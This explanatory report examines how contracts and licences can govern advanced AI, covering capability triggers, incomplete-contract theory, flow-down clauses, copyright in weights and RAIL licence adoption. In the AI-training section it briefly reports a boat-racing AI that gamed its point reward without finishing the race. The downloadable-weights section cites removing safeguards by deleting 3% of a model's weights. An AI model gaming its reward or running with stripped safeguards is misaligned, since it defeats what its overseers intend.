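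OpenAI benefits from high scores, but its explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies and the Provider Adapter as a measure of what a model can do with its maker's own tools. The Provider Adapter is usually more relevant to a safety trigger, because customers will use those tools too. A clause should therefore name the benchmark version, the harness and the settings, or specify the highest score anyone obtains under published conditions.

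Choosing "human level" instead of 90% would not have avoided the dispute, because human level can be measured in more than one way. People can solve all the games, according to ARC Prize. But the score also depends on how many actions a player takes, and OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set. Astra's Standard score is between 48% and 100%, although it comes from a different set of games.

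Careful readers can also confuse the numbers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large gain.

Even a perfectly specified score would measure only success at these games. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, because the games have fixed mechanics and goals and lack the real world's open-endedness. A benchmark works best as a trigger for duties that concern the skill it tests.

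### Training compute

The October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set limits on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The limits would apply to Microsoft's models if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before AGI was declared. OpenAI described the thresholds as significantly larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time, but did not publish the numbers.

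Compute has a major advantage over a test score because a developer can estimate it before training begins, so a duty can start before a dangerous model exists. For a common type of model, engineers estimate the number of training operations as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from).

Suppose a clause applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold. It then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ on further training to improve the model's reasoning. This brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, so whether the clause applies depends on whether it counts the further training. The drafter also has to decide whether to count failed runs and the computing an older model used to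 produce training data for the new one.

A larger problem than imprecise counting is that training compute is a poor measure of what a model can do. GPT-6 Astra had the same training compute in all twelve of ARC Prize's results, yet its scores ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%. A compute trigger misses improvements made after training through better tools, more memory or longer reasoning. It also misses a developer that reaches the same ability with fewer operations by finding a more efficient training method. Compute is still a reasonable trigger for a duty to test a model or notify someone.

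### Profits and the Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a financial trigger very different from the one in the Microsoft agreement. An AI company would sign a binding promise to donate part of its profits if they ever reached a "windfall", roughly defined as annual profit of at least 1% of gross world product, the total output of all countries. The other party to the contract would be a distributor, an organisation that receives the money and spends it for the common good. The distributor would therefore have a contractual right to the payment.

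Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profit within its bracket:

| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in that bracket to donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues gave the example of a company that makes $5 trillion in profit from AI in 2060, when they assumed gross world product would be $268 trillion in 2010 dollars. The company owes nothing on its first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, or just under 10% of its profit.

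The brackets prevent a sudden jump in what the company owes. If the 20% rate applied to all profit as soon as the company's profit passed 1% of world output, one more dollar of profit would raise its bill from about $24 billion to $536 billion. The company would then have a strong reason to keep its reported profit just below that threshold. Under the AGI clause, one declaration could likewise end valuable rights all at once, which gave both companies a reason to fight over the declaration.

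Tying the threshold to world output also keeps it meaningful as the economy grows. In the 2060 example, a company earning $100 billion would owe nothing, since that would be less than 0.04% of world output. The decision-maker needs little judgment, because the calculation uses the company's financial statements and an estimate of world output from a body such as the World Bank. The small payments in the second bracket also have a legal use, because a company that has already been paying will find it harder to argue later that it never meant the promise to be binding.

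Companies can manipulate their profits, though. A signatory might assign them to an affiliate that never signed, or reduce them by spending heavily on unnecessary equipment. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested using consolidated accounts, which combine the results of a whole corporate group, and extending the duty to affiliates. Those terms would deal with profit shifting better than with unnecessary spending.

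Persuading companies to sign is also difficult. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that the promise costs little when a windfall is unlikely, and that it could improve relations with staff and governments. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) used a mathematical model of companies racing to build transformative AI, and found that when no company has a clear lead, there is often a version of the clause that raises both safety and every company's expected payoff. This supports signing early, before anyone knows who will win, but the result is theoretical and depends on the model's assumptions about the race.

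Profit is a sensible trigger for a duty to share wealth, because the company has the money to pay when the duty begins. It is a bad indicator of danger, because a company can release a model capable of serious harm years before it makes any profit. When The Information reported the $100 billion test, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

### One trigger drafted three ways

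Suppose the AI developer in the running example agrees to suspend the biotechnology firm's access to biological design tools if the model becomes capable of giving dangerous help. Developers often use such capability thresholds in their own safety policies, but here the threshold is a contract term.

The simplest draft is a rule:

> The Developer shall suspend access when the Model scores 80% or more on Benchmark B.

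The developer can avoid triggering a clause based on a benchmark score by never running the test, or by running it with a harness that discards the model's reasoning and produces a score of 55%. The clause also fails if the organisation behind the benchmark changes the questions, or if the model is dangerous in a way the questions do not cover. It can also trigger the obligation unnecessarily, if a model scores 85% because it knows a lot about vaccines, even though it gives no useful help with weapons.

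A second draft uses a standard:

> The Developer shall suspend access when, in its reasonable opinion, the Model could materially help a trained biologist make a pathogen more dangerous.

Changes to a benchmark no longer matter, and the developer can consider any evidence. But because it earns fees from the firm, it may conclude that the help is not "material". Experts may honestly disagree about what counts as material, so it is difficult to prove that the developer's opinion was unreasonable. The draft also sets no date by which the developer must form an opinion, so it might never form one.

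The third draft combines a number, an outside decision-maker and a date:

> The Developer must suspend access when the Assessor finds that the Model could materially help a trained biologist make a pathogen more dangerous. The Assessor must presume this if the Model scores 80% or more on version 2 of Benchmark B, under whichever published settings give the highest score, unless other evidence shows otherwise. The Assessor may also make this finding at any lower score. If the Assessor has made no finding by 1 January 2028, the Developer must suspend access from that date until the Assessor finds that the Model could not give such help.

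The developer can no longer avoid the duty by choosing a convenient harness or putting off the decision. The knowledgeable but harmless model can remain available to its users, because the assessor may consider more than the score. With the date set, the two companies bear the consequences of delay, which gives them a reason to cooperate with the assessor. The date could also halt useful vaccine research if the assessor is slow, so the parties should choose one that leaves enough time for testing.

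This draft still fails if the developer gives the assessor a weaker version of the model than the firm receives, or if the assessor depends on the developer for its income. The firm could also move its work to another supplier. And the two companies could delete the clause, as Microsoft and OpenAI apparently did with theirs, unless the contract gives an outside body an enforceable right to object.

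## Writing terms for developments nobody can foresee

A trigger clause can only name an event that its drafters had in mind. A fast-moving technology will also produce events that nobody foresaw, and the contract will contain no terms for them. Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not specify what happens in some situations that may arise. Since the 1980s, they have studied who gets to decide in those situations and which investments people avoid making as a result.

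### Why contracts leave gaps

A contract can look complete and still leave out part of what the parties meant. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) show this in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* with the example of a farmer who agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side would expect delivery if a hurricane destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas were rotten.

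Some gaps in a contract are oversights. Others save the parties the expense of imagining each contingency, drafting a term for it and perhaps proving in court that it occurred. Still others concern facts that no term can usefully cover, either because a judge could not verify them or because nobody can describe them clearly in advance.

Drafters leave other gaps on purpose. They may expect to renegotiate once they know more, or prefer to let a judge with better information decide. One side may also keep quiet to protect a secret. An AI developer that expects its next model to be far better at biology might not propose a clause about that improvement, since doing so would reveal that it expects one.

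A precise term can do harm if it covers only part of a job. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a standard example from economics, in which a school pays teachers a fixed salary because bonuses for test scores would lead them to neglect creative problem-solving. A contract that paid an AI developer for each completed safety test could likewise lead the developer's staff to neglect odd results that no test covers.

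### Who decides when the contract has no answer

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguished the specific rights that a contract lists from residual control rights, which cover everything the contract leaves open. They argued that the owner of an asset holds the residual rights over it. If a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer and the book then sells unexpectedly well, the printer decides whether to print more, because the printer owns the press.

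The publisher can still offer to pay for a second run. Grossman and Hart assumed that the publisher and printer would bargain at no cost and with the same information, so the two would always agree to print more copies if that was worth doing. But the printer would get a larger share of the gain than if the publisher owned the press.

Hart and Moore later reduced ownership to a single power, the power to exclude others from the asset (*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, 1990). This describes an AI model on its developer's servers quite well. If the biotechnology firm's contract covers today's model but not its successor, the developer decides whether the firm may use the successor, and on what conditions.

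Residual control matters for safety as well as price. Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), described US government contracts with private prison companies. These contracts cover food, hygiene, health care and much else in detail, but Hart and two colleagues argued that they leave important gaps on the use of force and the quality of guards. A company can therefore save money by hiring unqualified guards without breaking its contract. Hart cited some evidence of more violence in private prisons. An AI supplier under a detailed contract has the same incentive to economise on any testing the contract does not mention.

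### How renegotiation discourages investment

Suppose the biotechnology firm could spend $10 million adapting its laboratory software to the developer's models. The work would create a surplus of $16 million, but only if the firm can use the next model, which the contract does not mention. The investment is worth making, because it would leave the two companies $6 million better off in total.

By the time the next model comes out, the firm has spent its $10 million and cannot get it back. The developer can refuse access, and the $16 million would then be lost, so the firm has to bargain. If they split the $16 million equally, each gets $8 million and the firm loses $2 million overall. If the firm foresees this, it will not invest. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

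The firm invests only if it expects to keep more than 62.5% (10/16) of the surplus. The developer would gain from promising the firm that share, but a promise of "fair terms for future models" may be too vague to enforce.

In Hart's example, a company builds a power plant next to a coal mine. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, and the supply contract doesn't limit it. The mine's owner can lawfully deliver high-ash coal and demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal. A company that expects this may build its plant at an equal distance from several mines, even though transport will cost more. An AI customer does something similar when it writes software that works with several suppliers' models.

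The plant could also buy the mine, but then the mine's manager would need the plant's permission to try any new idea and might have to share the gains, so she would have less reason to look for one. Hart recalls that he and Moore showed in 1988 how a contract could give the plant all the bargaining power without a change of ownership, but this has the same drawback. If the manager cut her costs from $50 to $40 a tonne, the plant would cut its offer from just over $50 to just over $40, and she would gain nothing.

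An advance payment is sometimes the simplest solution. In the $16 million example, the developer could pay the firm $4 million at signing, on condition that the firm adapts its software. After the later split, the firm would be $2 million ahead and the developer $4 million ahead. This works only if a court could tell whether the firm had done the work properly. A contract can require a power plant to build on a certain site, but it is harder to specify a boiler that burns one mine's coal efficiently.

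The problem gets worse as more people can block the deal. Hart and Moore imagined a chef who could spend 100 learning a cuisine worth 240 to a tycoon who entertains on a yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the tycoon and the skipper to agree. He expects a third of the gain, or 80, so he does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef bargains only with him and expects half, or 120, so he learns it.

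A public safety body can be given the right to object when two companies want to relax a restriction, provided it is forbidden to take money or any other benefit for its consent. If it could sell its consent, the biotechnology firm's share of the $16 million would fall to about $5.3 million. The ban prevents the body from taking part of the surplus but still lets it refuse permission.

### An objection from Maskin and Tirole

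The theory makes the odd assumption that people cannot describe future events well enough to write terms about them, yet can calculate what those events will be worth to them and adjust their investments accordingly. Tirole (1999) discussed this tension in a survey of the field. Klein (2013), in *Hart on Incomplete Contracts*, noted that the ownership theory did not explicitly explain why contracts are incomplete, and that critics saw this as a major weakness.

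Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue formally that parties who can forecast the probabilities of their possible gains and losses can write a contract about those and fill in the physical details later. For example, they can agree now how to divide the earnings from the next AI model without knowing what it will do.

The difficulty is making people report their costs and gains honestly. Maskin and Tirole drew on earlier work to design a procedure, which can be illustrated with the coal mine:

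1. The mine's manager, whose true cost is $40 a tonne, announces a cost of $60, because the contract pays more for expensive coal.
2. The power plant challenges her, claiming that the cost is $40. She has to pay a large fine to a third party.
3. The contract then gives her the chance to sell at $50, halfway between the two figures. At her true cost she would make $10 a tonne, so she accepts. This proves that she lied, and the plant receives the fine.
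4. If her cost really were $60, she would refuse to sell at a loss. The plant would then have to pay a fine for its false challenge.

The manager can foresee all this, so she announces the true cost at the start and nobody pays a fine. The parties get the result they want without either buying the other.

Hart and Moore (1998) replied in *Foundations of incomplete contracts* with a formal model in which contracts are still incomplete. According to Hart, the reply depends on three conditions: the parties care only about their average gain and not about risk, they cannot use a third party, and they are always free to renegotiate after any procedure has ended. Renegotiation lets them undo the penalties meant to keep them honest. But Maskin and Tirole found that their result survives renegotiation in the usual models if the parties are even slightly averse to risk.

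Hart was uncomfortable with the three conditions, but he gave more weight to the fact that, 18 years after Maskin and Tirole's paper, he knew of no real contract that used such a procedure. He concluded that people are not fully rational, and changed his research agenda. An article on VoxEU attributed the change to Maskin and Tirole's argument.

The objection is useful in practice because drafters who cannot describe a future technology can still write terms about money, as the Windfall Clause does with its profit brackets. But Maskin and Tirole's contracts cover only the parties' payoffs, so even a perfect division of them would not protect outsiders.

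### What courts and relationships add

Courts fill some gaps in contracts with implied terms, which bind the parties although nobody wrote them down. When the parties have left out something essential, American courts may supply a term that is reasonable in the circumstances. English courts are stricter and imply a term into a particular contract only if it is so obvious that it goes without saying, or if the contract would lack commercial or practical coherence without it. Courts in both countries can also release the parties when an unforeseen event makes performance impossible or radically different from what they agreed.

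None of this helps much with a new AI capability. A contract for access to a model still makes commercial sense without a ban on a use nobody had imagined, so an English court would probably not add one. If courts rewrote contracts more freely, people could rely less on the written terms when deciding whether to invest. Courts also rule after the event. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) complain in *Law at the Speed of AI* that legal questions about AI agents get answered slowly and retrospectively, if at all.

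Drafters cannot rely on a court to supply terms the parties left open. English courts generally refuse to enforce a bare agreement to agree, so a clause that leaves the price of the next model "to be agreed" may be unenforceable. A clause that provides a formula for the price, or names an independent expert to set it, is much safer.

Many companies rely instead on a relational contract, an informal understanding that they keep because they want to go on dealing with each other. In the hold-up example, suppose a new model comes out every year and the firm has to spend $10 million each time. Under the companies' understanding, the developer takes only $4 million of each year's surplus and the firm keeps $12 million, a profit of $2 million a year. The developer could demand $8 million this year, but the firm would then stop investing and the developer would get nothing afterwards. If the developer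 expects to deal with the firm for at least three years, it earns at least $12 million by keeping to the understanding, ignoring interest.

The understanding breaks down once both companies know they are in their last year of working together. It also weakens if the developer thinks its next model will make so much money that one customer no longer matters. So informal restraint may fail just as a technology becomes much more powerful, which is when the written terms are most likely to be out of date. Legal scholars use "relational contract" more broadly, to include duties from custom and shared expectations, but these too mainly protect the parties to the relationship.

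### Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield on AI training

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compared contracts with the reward functions in reinforcement learning, a method that trains an AI system by scoring its behaviour. A reward function, like a contract, cannot cover every situation. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle through the targets that earned points without finishing the race.

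In another of their examples, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and someone later puts a vase in its path. The robot has no reason to avoid the vase, because its reward depends only on boxes. A human worker with an equally narrow contract would walk around the vase, because law and custom supply the term that her contract lacks. She knows that her employer could charge her for the damage or dismiss her, and she would probably feel ashamed.

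Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjectured that any robust way of making AI systems do what people want will need similar support from outside the reward function. Whether it is acceptable to break a vase depends on what is in the boxes and what the vase means to its owners, so they did not propose programming in one community's values. The conjecture does not show how to build such a system, and the robot is much simpler than a modern language model, which has learned much about human customs from text. Still, the conjecture gives drafters a reason not to assume that an AI agent carrying out a contract will fill gaps as an employee would.

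### How long drafting takes

Renegotiation is an option only if the parties can finish before the technology changes again. The time this takes varies enormously:

| Instrument | Work began | Signed or published | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | September 2024 | July 2025 | Voluntary; the legal duties it supports applied from August 2025 | About 9 months to publication |
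| New START, a US–Russian nuclear arms treaty | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 21 months |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 25 months |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2024, with many duties applying later | 39 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | About 17 years |

The negotiators of New START could reuse definitions and inspection methods from an earlier treaty between the same two countries. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to get many states to accept inspections of commercial chemical plants. A contract between two parties can be drafted much faster. OpenAI, for example, drafted its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon in days.

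One measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks a system can complete, judged by how long they would take a skilled person. Suppose this length doubles every four months. Over a two-year negotiation, it would double six times. If the best systems could complete one-hour tasks when the talks began, they could complete 64-hour tasks, or eight working days' worth, by the end. At the same rate, the length would have grown about fivefold, a little over two doublings, while the EU code was being written.

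A 64-fold increase in this measure would not make AI 64 times as capable or dangerous. Researchers usually define the measure by the tasks that a system completes half the time, and a system that fails the other half may still need close supervision. Most of the tasks are in software, so the figure is weak evidence of what AI can do in laboratory biology. The figure also depends heavily on the doubling time. If the measure doubled every seven months, it would grow only about 11-fold in two years.

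The calculation also doesn't show that the trend will last. Over the 17 years that the Chemical Weapons Convention took, a doubling every four months would turn a one-hour task into one lasting about 257 billion years, which is longer than the age of the universe. A draft also becomes outdated only where its terms depend on what AI can do. After six doublings, a list of the models capable of helping to design pathogens would be useless, but a ban on designing them would make as much sense as before.

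### Repairs and their cost in certainty

A drafter can deal with the unknown by ruling out a few outcomes now and leaving the rest for later. Hart and Moore (2004), in *Agreeing Now to Agree Later*, modelled a contract as a list of outcomes. The parties commit themselves not to consider anything off the list, and they bargain freely over what is on it. A long list keeps them flexible but may discourage investment, as Hart and Moore explain, while a short list protects investment but sometimes forces the parties to accept a bad result. In a safety agreement, the intolerable uses should come off the list permanently. For everything else, the drafter has several ways of allowing for later changes:

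| Repair | What the parties know when they sign | What they do not know |
|---|---|---|
| Review date | When they will discuss changes | Whether they will agree on any |
| Expiry clause | The last day of the duty or permission | What will replace it, if anything |
| Annex with its own amendment procedure | The general duty, and how its details can change | What the details will be, and what they will cost |
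| Delegation to an expert body | Who will decide, and by what test | The decision |
| Interim terms | What applies now | How long it will apply |

Review dates are the weakest way to keep terms up to date, because they oblige the parties to discuss the terms but not to change them. Parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a review conference about every five years, and the conferences of 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed final document. A party that benefits from the existing terms can let a review pass without agreeing to any change. A review clause should therefore specify what happens if the parties disagree.

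An expiry clause, such as the 2032 limit on Microsoft's licence from OpenAI, solves that problem because the term ends unless someone acts. But when renewal is due, the party that needs it less can demand concessions from the other. New START ran for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five, which the United States and Russia agreed in 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired. For a dangerous technology, it is usually better to let permissions expire and keep prohibitions in force, so that delay hurts the party that wants to use the technology while the public stays protected.

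**Annexes** separate a stable duty from details that will go out of date. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons in general terms, and an annex lists specific chemicals for inspection. In November 2019 its members agreed to add Novichok nerve agents to the list, and the change took effect in June 2020 without new ratifications. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can similarly tighten controls on chemicals it already covers without new ratifications. Each party risks having to accept later details that it would have rejected at the start. Limiting how far an annex can change reduces that risk.

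Delegation to an expert body goes further, because it gives residual control to someone with no share in the surplus. That removes the motive for hold-up, but an outsider may know too little to use the power well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe an economic model that separates formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (the ability to get one's way in practice). An expert panel that has to rely on a developer's own test results may have only formal authority. The model also implies that if the panel knows enough to overrule the developer often, the developer has less reason to investigate its own systems. A contract can compensate by making that investigation a separate duty.

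Interim terms let work begin while the parties negotiate, but they can last much longer than anyone planned. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. If the interim terms suit one side, that side has no reason to finish negotiating. Interim terms should therefore have an end date or become less attractive to both sides over time.

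Venture capital contracts use another method, combining a trigger clause with a transfer of control. Hart reports research on start-up deals in which the investor may take control of the board if earnings fall below an agreed level, while the founder keeps or regains control if the company does well. The parties need to agree only on who should decide in a crisis, without predicting what the right decision will be. An AI contract could similarly move decisions about access from the developer to an independent assessor once a model passes an agreed test.

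To automate part of the process, Blycha and colleagues propose linking each AI agent to machine-readable legal terms that software checks whenever the agent acts. A "legal context clause" would apply the law in force at that moment, so the parties would not have to amend the contract after each new statute. But they would be accepting laws that had not yet been written, and vague laws would be hard for software to apply. Blycha and colleagues list drafting as one limit of their design and empirical validation as an open question.

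### A clause for the next model

The developer and the biotechnology firm could combine several of these repairs:

> 1. The Customer must not use any model that the Developer supplies, now or later, to design a pathogen. This ban has no expiry date.
> 2. The Customer may use the biological design tools of a new model only for purposes that the Assessor has approved. The Customer keeps its access to the previous model until the Assessor decides.
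> 3. The Developer may raise the Customer's annual fee by no more than $4 million for the use of a new model with approved tools.
> 4. Each approval ends after twelve months unless the Assessor renews it.

The ban covers models that do not exist yet, so the drafter does not have to predict what they can do. The assessor decides which of their other uses are acceptable. Access to the previous model is the interim term. Only the approvals expire, so an assessor who does nothing cannot make the contract more permissive.

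The fee limit deals with hold-up. If the new model creates the expected surplus of $16 million, the firm keeps at least $12 million of it and can recover its $10 million investment. But the developer might respond by supplying a cut-down version, so the contract should require it to give the firm the same version as other customers.

The assessor's freedom to refuse can also discourage investment. If the chance of refusal is one in six, the firm's expected return is five-sixths of $12 million, or exactly $10 million. If the chance is any higher, the firm will not invest, even if its research is harmless. The assessor can reduce this uncertainty by publishing its criteria and giving a preliminary opinion before the firm spends the money, as long as the assessor can still change its mind when it sees what the new model can do.

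## Carrying use restrictions to later users through licences

The ban on designing pathogens binds the biotechnology firm because the firm agreed to it. But a model often passes through several companies before anyone uses it. Suppose the developer sells access through a cloud provider, the firm rents the model from the cloud provider to build an application, and a laboratory subscribes to the application. The developer has a contract only with the cloud provider. The laboratory has a contractual duty to obey the ban only if each agreement in the chain repeats it.

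### From the developer to the laboratory

A flow-down clause obliges the recipient to impose the same restriction on the next recipient. For example:

> 1. The Recipient must not use the Model to design a pathogen.
> 2. Before giving anyone access to the Model, or to a product built on it, the Recipient must get that person to agree to this whole clause, including this paragraph.
> 3. The Developer may enforce this clause against anyone who has agreed to it.

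Without the words "including this paragraph", the cloud provider would have to bind the firm, but the firm would not have to bind the laboratory. Paragraph 3 deals with privity. It gives a court evidence that the parties meant the developer to have a claim against the laboratory, although the two never signed anything with each other.

| Step | Agreement that carries the ban | How the ban can get lost |
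|---|---|---|
| Developer to cloud provider | Negotiated resale contract | The contract lets the cloud provider apply its own, looser policy |
| Cloud provider to firm | Standard cloud terms | The terms ban pathogen design but don't require the firm to bind its users |
| Firm to laboratory | The application's terms of service | The firm omits the ban or never shows the terms |
| Laboratory to anyone else | Usually none | The laboratory publishes the model's output, and readers have agreed to nothing |

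If the firm omits the ban, the laboratory breaks no promise by designing a pathogen. The developer can complain only that the firm failed to pass the ban on, and may struggle to prove that this failure lost it any money. It could threaten to cut off the cloud provider, but the threat is not very credible because carrying it out would punish many innocent customers. A good flow-down clause therefore also requires each company to be able to suspend a single user.

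No clause fully controls how a model's output is used once a user shares it. Henderson and Lemley (2024) point out in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that the terms of service do not bind people who get the output from a user. If a user posts it online, others can use it for anything the law allows, including training a competing model.

A legislature can require developers to pass use restrictions on to their licensees. California's AI Transparency Act, as Henderson and Lemley describe it, does this for hidden labels in AI-generated content. A developer covered by the Act must require its licensees, by contract, to keep the system able to add the labels. A developer that learns a licensee has disabled them must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The statute imposes the duty to stop, so that duty does not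 depend on how well the contract is drafted.

### Hosted access and downloadable weights

Henderson and Lemley found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had similar usage policies, which banned illegal activity, harassment, invasion of privacy and impersonation. The companies did not back every restriction with a technical safeguard. For example, several policies restricted unsupervised medical, legal and financial advice, but the models answered requests for it.

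The supplier of a hosted model can still examine requests and close accounts. In January 2024, OpenAI banned a developer that had used its model to imitate the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips. But requests may be confidential, and a firm with a secret vaccine programme may not want its supplier to read them. If a cloud provider runs the model on its own servers, the model's developer may not see any requests, so the contract has to require the cloud provider to monitor them.

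A developer has much less control over a model whose weights (its parameters) can be downloaded. Someone who has the weights can run the model privately, so the developer cannot read the requests, close an account or recall the copy. Users can also remove built-in safeguards. Henderson and Lemley cite an experiment in which deleting 3% of a model's weights removed its safeguards.

The user of a downloaded model may never have agreed to any terms. Meta and Stability AI, which makes image generators, require users to click to accept their terms on the official download pages, but other people re-upload the models with the terms altered or missing. To restrain someone who downloads one of those copies, the developer needs a right that doesn't depend on agreement. Patents give the Broad Institute such a right over CRISPR, and copyright is the obvious candidate for AI models.

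### Breaking a promise or exceeding a licence

American courts distinguish covenants from conditions in copyright licences. A covenant is only a promise, so breaking it is a breach of contract, while ignoring a condition can be copyright infringement because the condition limits the permission itself.

*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) concerned free software that Robert Jacobsen had released under a licence letting anyone copy, modify and distribute it if they met certain conditions. Katzer copied and changed some files without describing the changes or including the licence information (Stanford CIS, 2008). The trial court found only a possible breach of contract and refused an injunction. The appeal court disagreed and held that the terms were enforceable copyright conditions. The distinction mattered because someone who gives software away loses little money from a breach, so contract damages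 might be close to nothing.

*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) concerned Glider, a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically. Blizzard's licence banned such bots. Sookman (2010), in *Teachings from the Blizzard WoW case*, explains that the court treated the ban as a covenant. A breach is copyright infringement only if the broken term is connected to one of the copyright holder's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution, and using a bot did not infringe any of those rights.

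Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions Versus Contract Covenants* (2011) says the rulings are probably consistent because Jacobsen's conditions concerned modifying and distributing the software. Blizzard could still pursue a claim that MDY had wrongfully interfered with its contracts with players. An AI developer might bring a similar claim against a company that sells tools for breaking the developer's usage policy.

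A ban on designing pathogens looks more like the bot ban, since it concerns what people do with a model after copying it. Calling the ban a "condition" may not change that. Paragraph 2 of the flow-down clause is closer to Jacobsen's terms, because it controls who may pass the model on and with what notice. A drafter should therefore permit redistribution only if the recipient gets the licence terms.

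### Does copyright cover model weights?

These arguments work only if somebody owns a copyright in the weights. Henderson and Lemley think this is unlikely in most cases in the United States, for two main reasons. First, US copyright requires a human author, but an automated process sets the billions of values in a model. People choose the data and the training method, but Henderson and Lemley compare this to instructing a commissioned artist. Second, US copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a method for turning inputs into outputs.

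A reasonable counterargument is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't read it, and users copy weights just as literally. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, but nobody wrote the weights. They also doubt that a developer could claim the weights as a compilation of its training data, which it mostly collected automatically and does not own. The software that runs the weights probably qualifies for copyright, but users can replace it with other software.

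Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract, and federal law may block even that. The Copyright Act overrides (preempts) state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one federal appeal court held that a simple two-party contract is not equivalent, so contract claims nearly always survive. Another court disagreed in 2022, when it rejected a claim by the website Genius that Google had breached its terms by copying song lyrics from it. Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim amounted to a copyright claim.

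Preemption threatens bans on copying more than bans on harmful use. A promise not to design pathogens resembles nothing in the Copyright Act, and Henderson and Lemley accept that some narrow terms of this kind may be enforceable. Even then, they would bind only the people who agreed to them.

### What RAIL and Llama licences require

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) argued that developers should put use restrictions into licences to complement legislation. These licences are called Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. The OpenRAIL versions allow otherwise unlimited use, modification and distribution as long as the restrictions are passed on with the model.

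*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) sorts 77 clauses from seven licences, including Llama 2's, into 22 kinds of restriction. Nearly all the licences cover discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. The licence for BLOOM, a multilingual language model, also bans using the model to give medical advice or predict whether a person will commit a crime. All seven licences have a flow-down clause, which requires anyone who passes the model on to include the original restrictions.

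None of the 22 kinds of use restriction mentions pathogens. A developer that wanted to stop work on them would have to rely on general clauses about illegal acts or bodily harm, which might not cover risky but lawful research.

Meta's Llama licences also restrict behaviour, but they protect Meta's commercial interests too. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires users to comply with a separate acceptable use policy, which it incorporates by reference, and to keep an attribution notice in every copy they distribute. A company needs a separate licence from Meta if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 4 came out. This requirement does not apply to companies that pass 700 million later.

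Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* requires companies to tell end users about any known dangers of their AI systems. It also withholds rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the European Union, though they may still be end users of products that contain these models.

Llama 2's licence banned using the model's output to improve other large language models. Meta dropped the ban in Llama 3.1 and instead required the names of derivative models to start with "Llama".

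### Adoption and compliance

RAIL licences spread quickly at first. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, McDuff and colleagues found them on 1% of licensed repositories in September 2022 and 24.0% (41,700 of 174,163) in January 2024. RAIL licences ranked fourth among licence types by downloads.

In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) later counted about 1.7 million models, almost 650,000 of which had licences. RAIL licences accounted for 12.1%, compared with 61.5% for ordinary open-source licences. If the two counts are comparable, the number of RAIL-licensed models nearly doubled while their share halved.

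The 2025 study also analysed 308 licences made with an online generator, which included 10 restrictions automatically and offered 15 more. Users were least likely to add restrictions on activities that risk death or injury. McDuff and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to imagine a text generator causing such harm.

Adoption of these licences is weak evidence that users comply with them. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, examined whether programmers keep a model's licence restrictions when they build applications with it. The researchers searched Python files on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for the names of 9,112 popular models. They then used automated code analysis to confirm which programs ran the models, which left 136,375 repositories. Finally, they compared each model's licence with the licences in the repositories that used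 it.

The study found licence conflicts in 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a repository. Most of these (84.9%) involved a model with an AI-specific licence and an application with a permissive one, such as the MIT licence, which requires little more than attribution. Only 0.4% of applications built on models with AI-specific licences kept a licence of that type.

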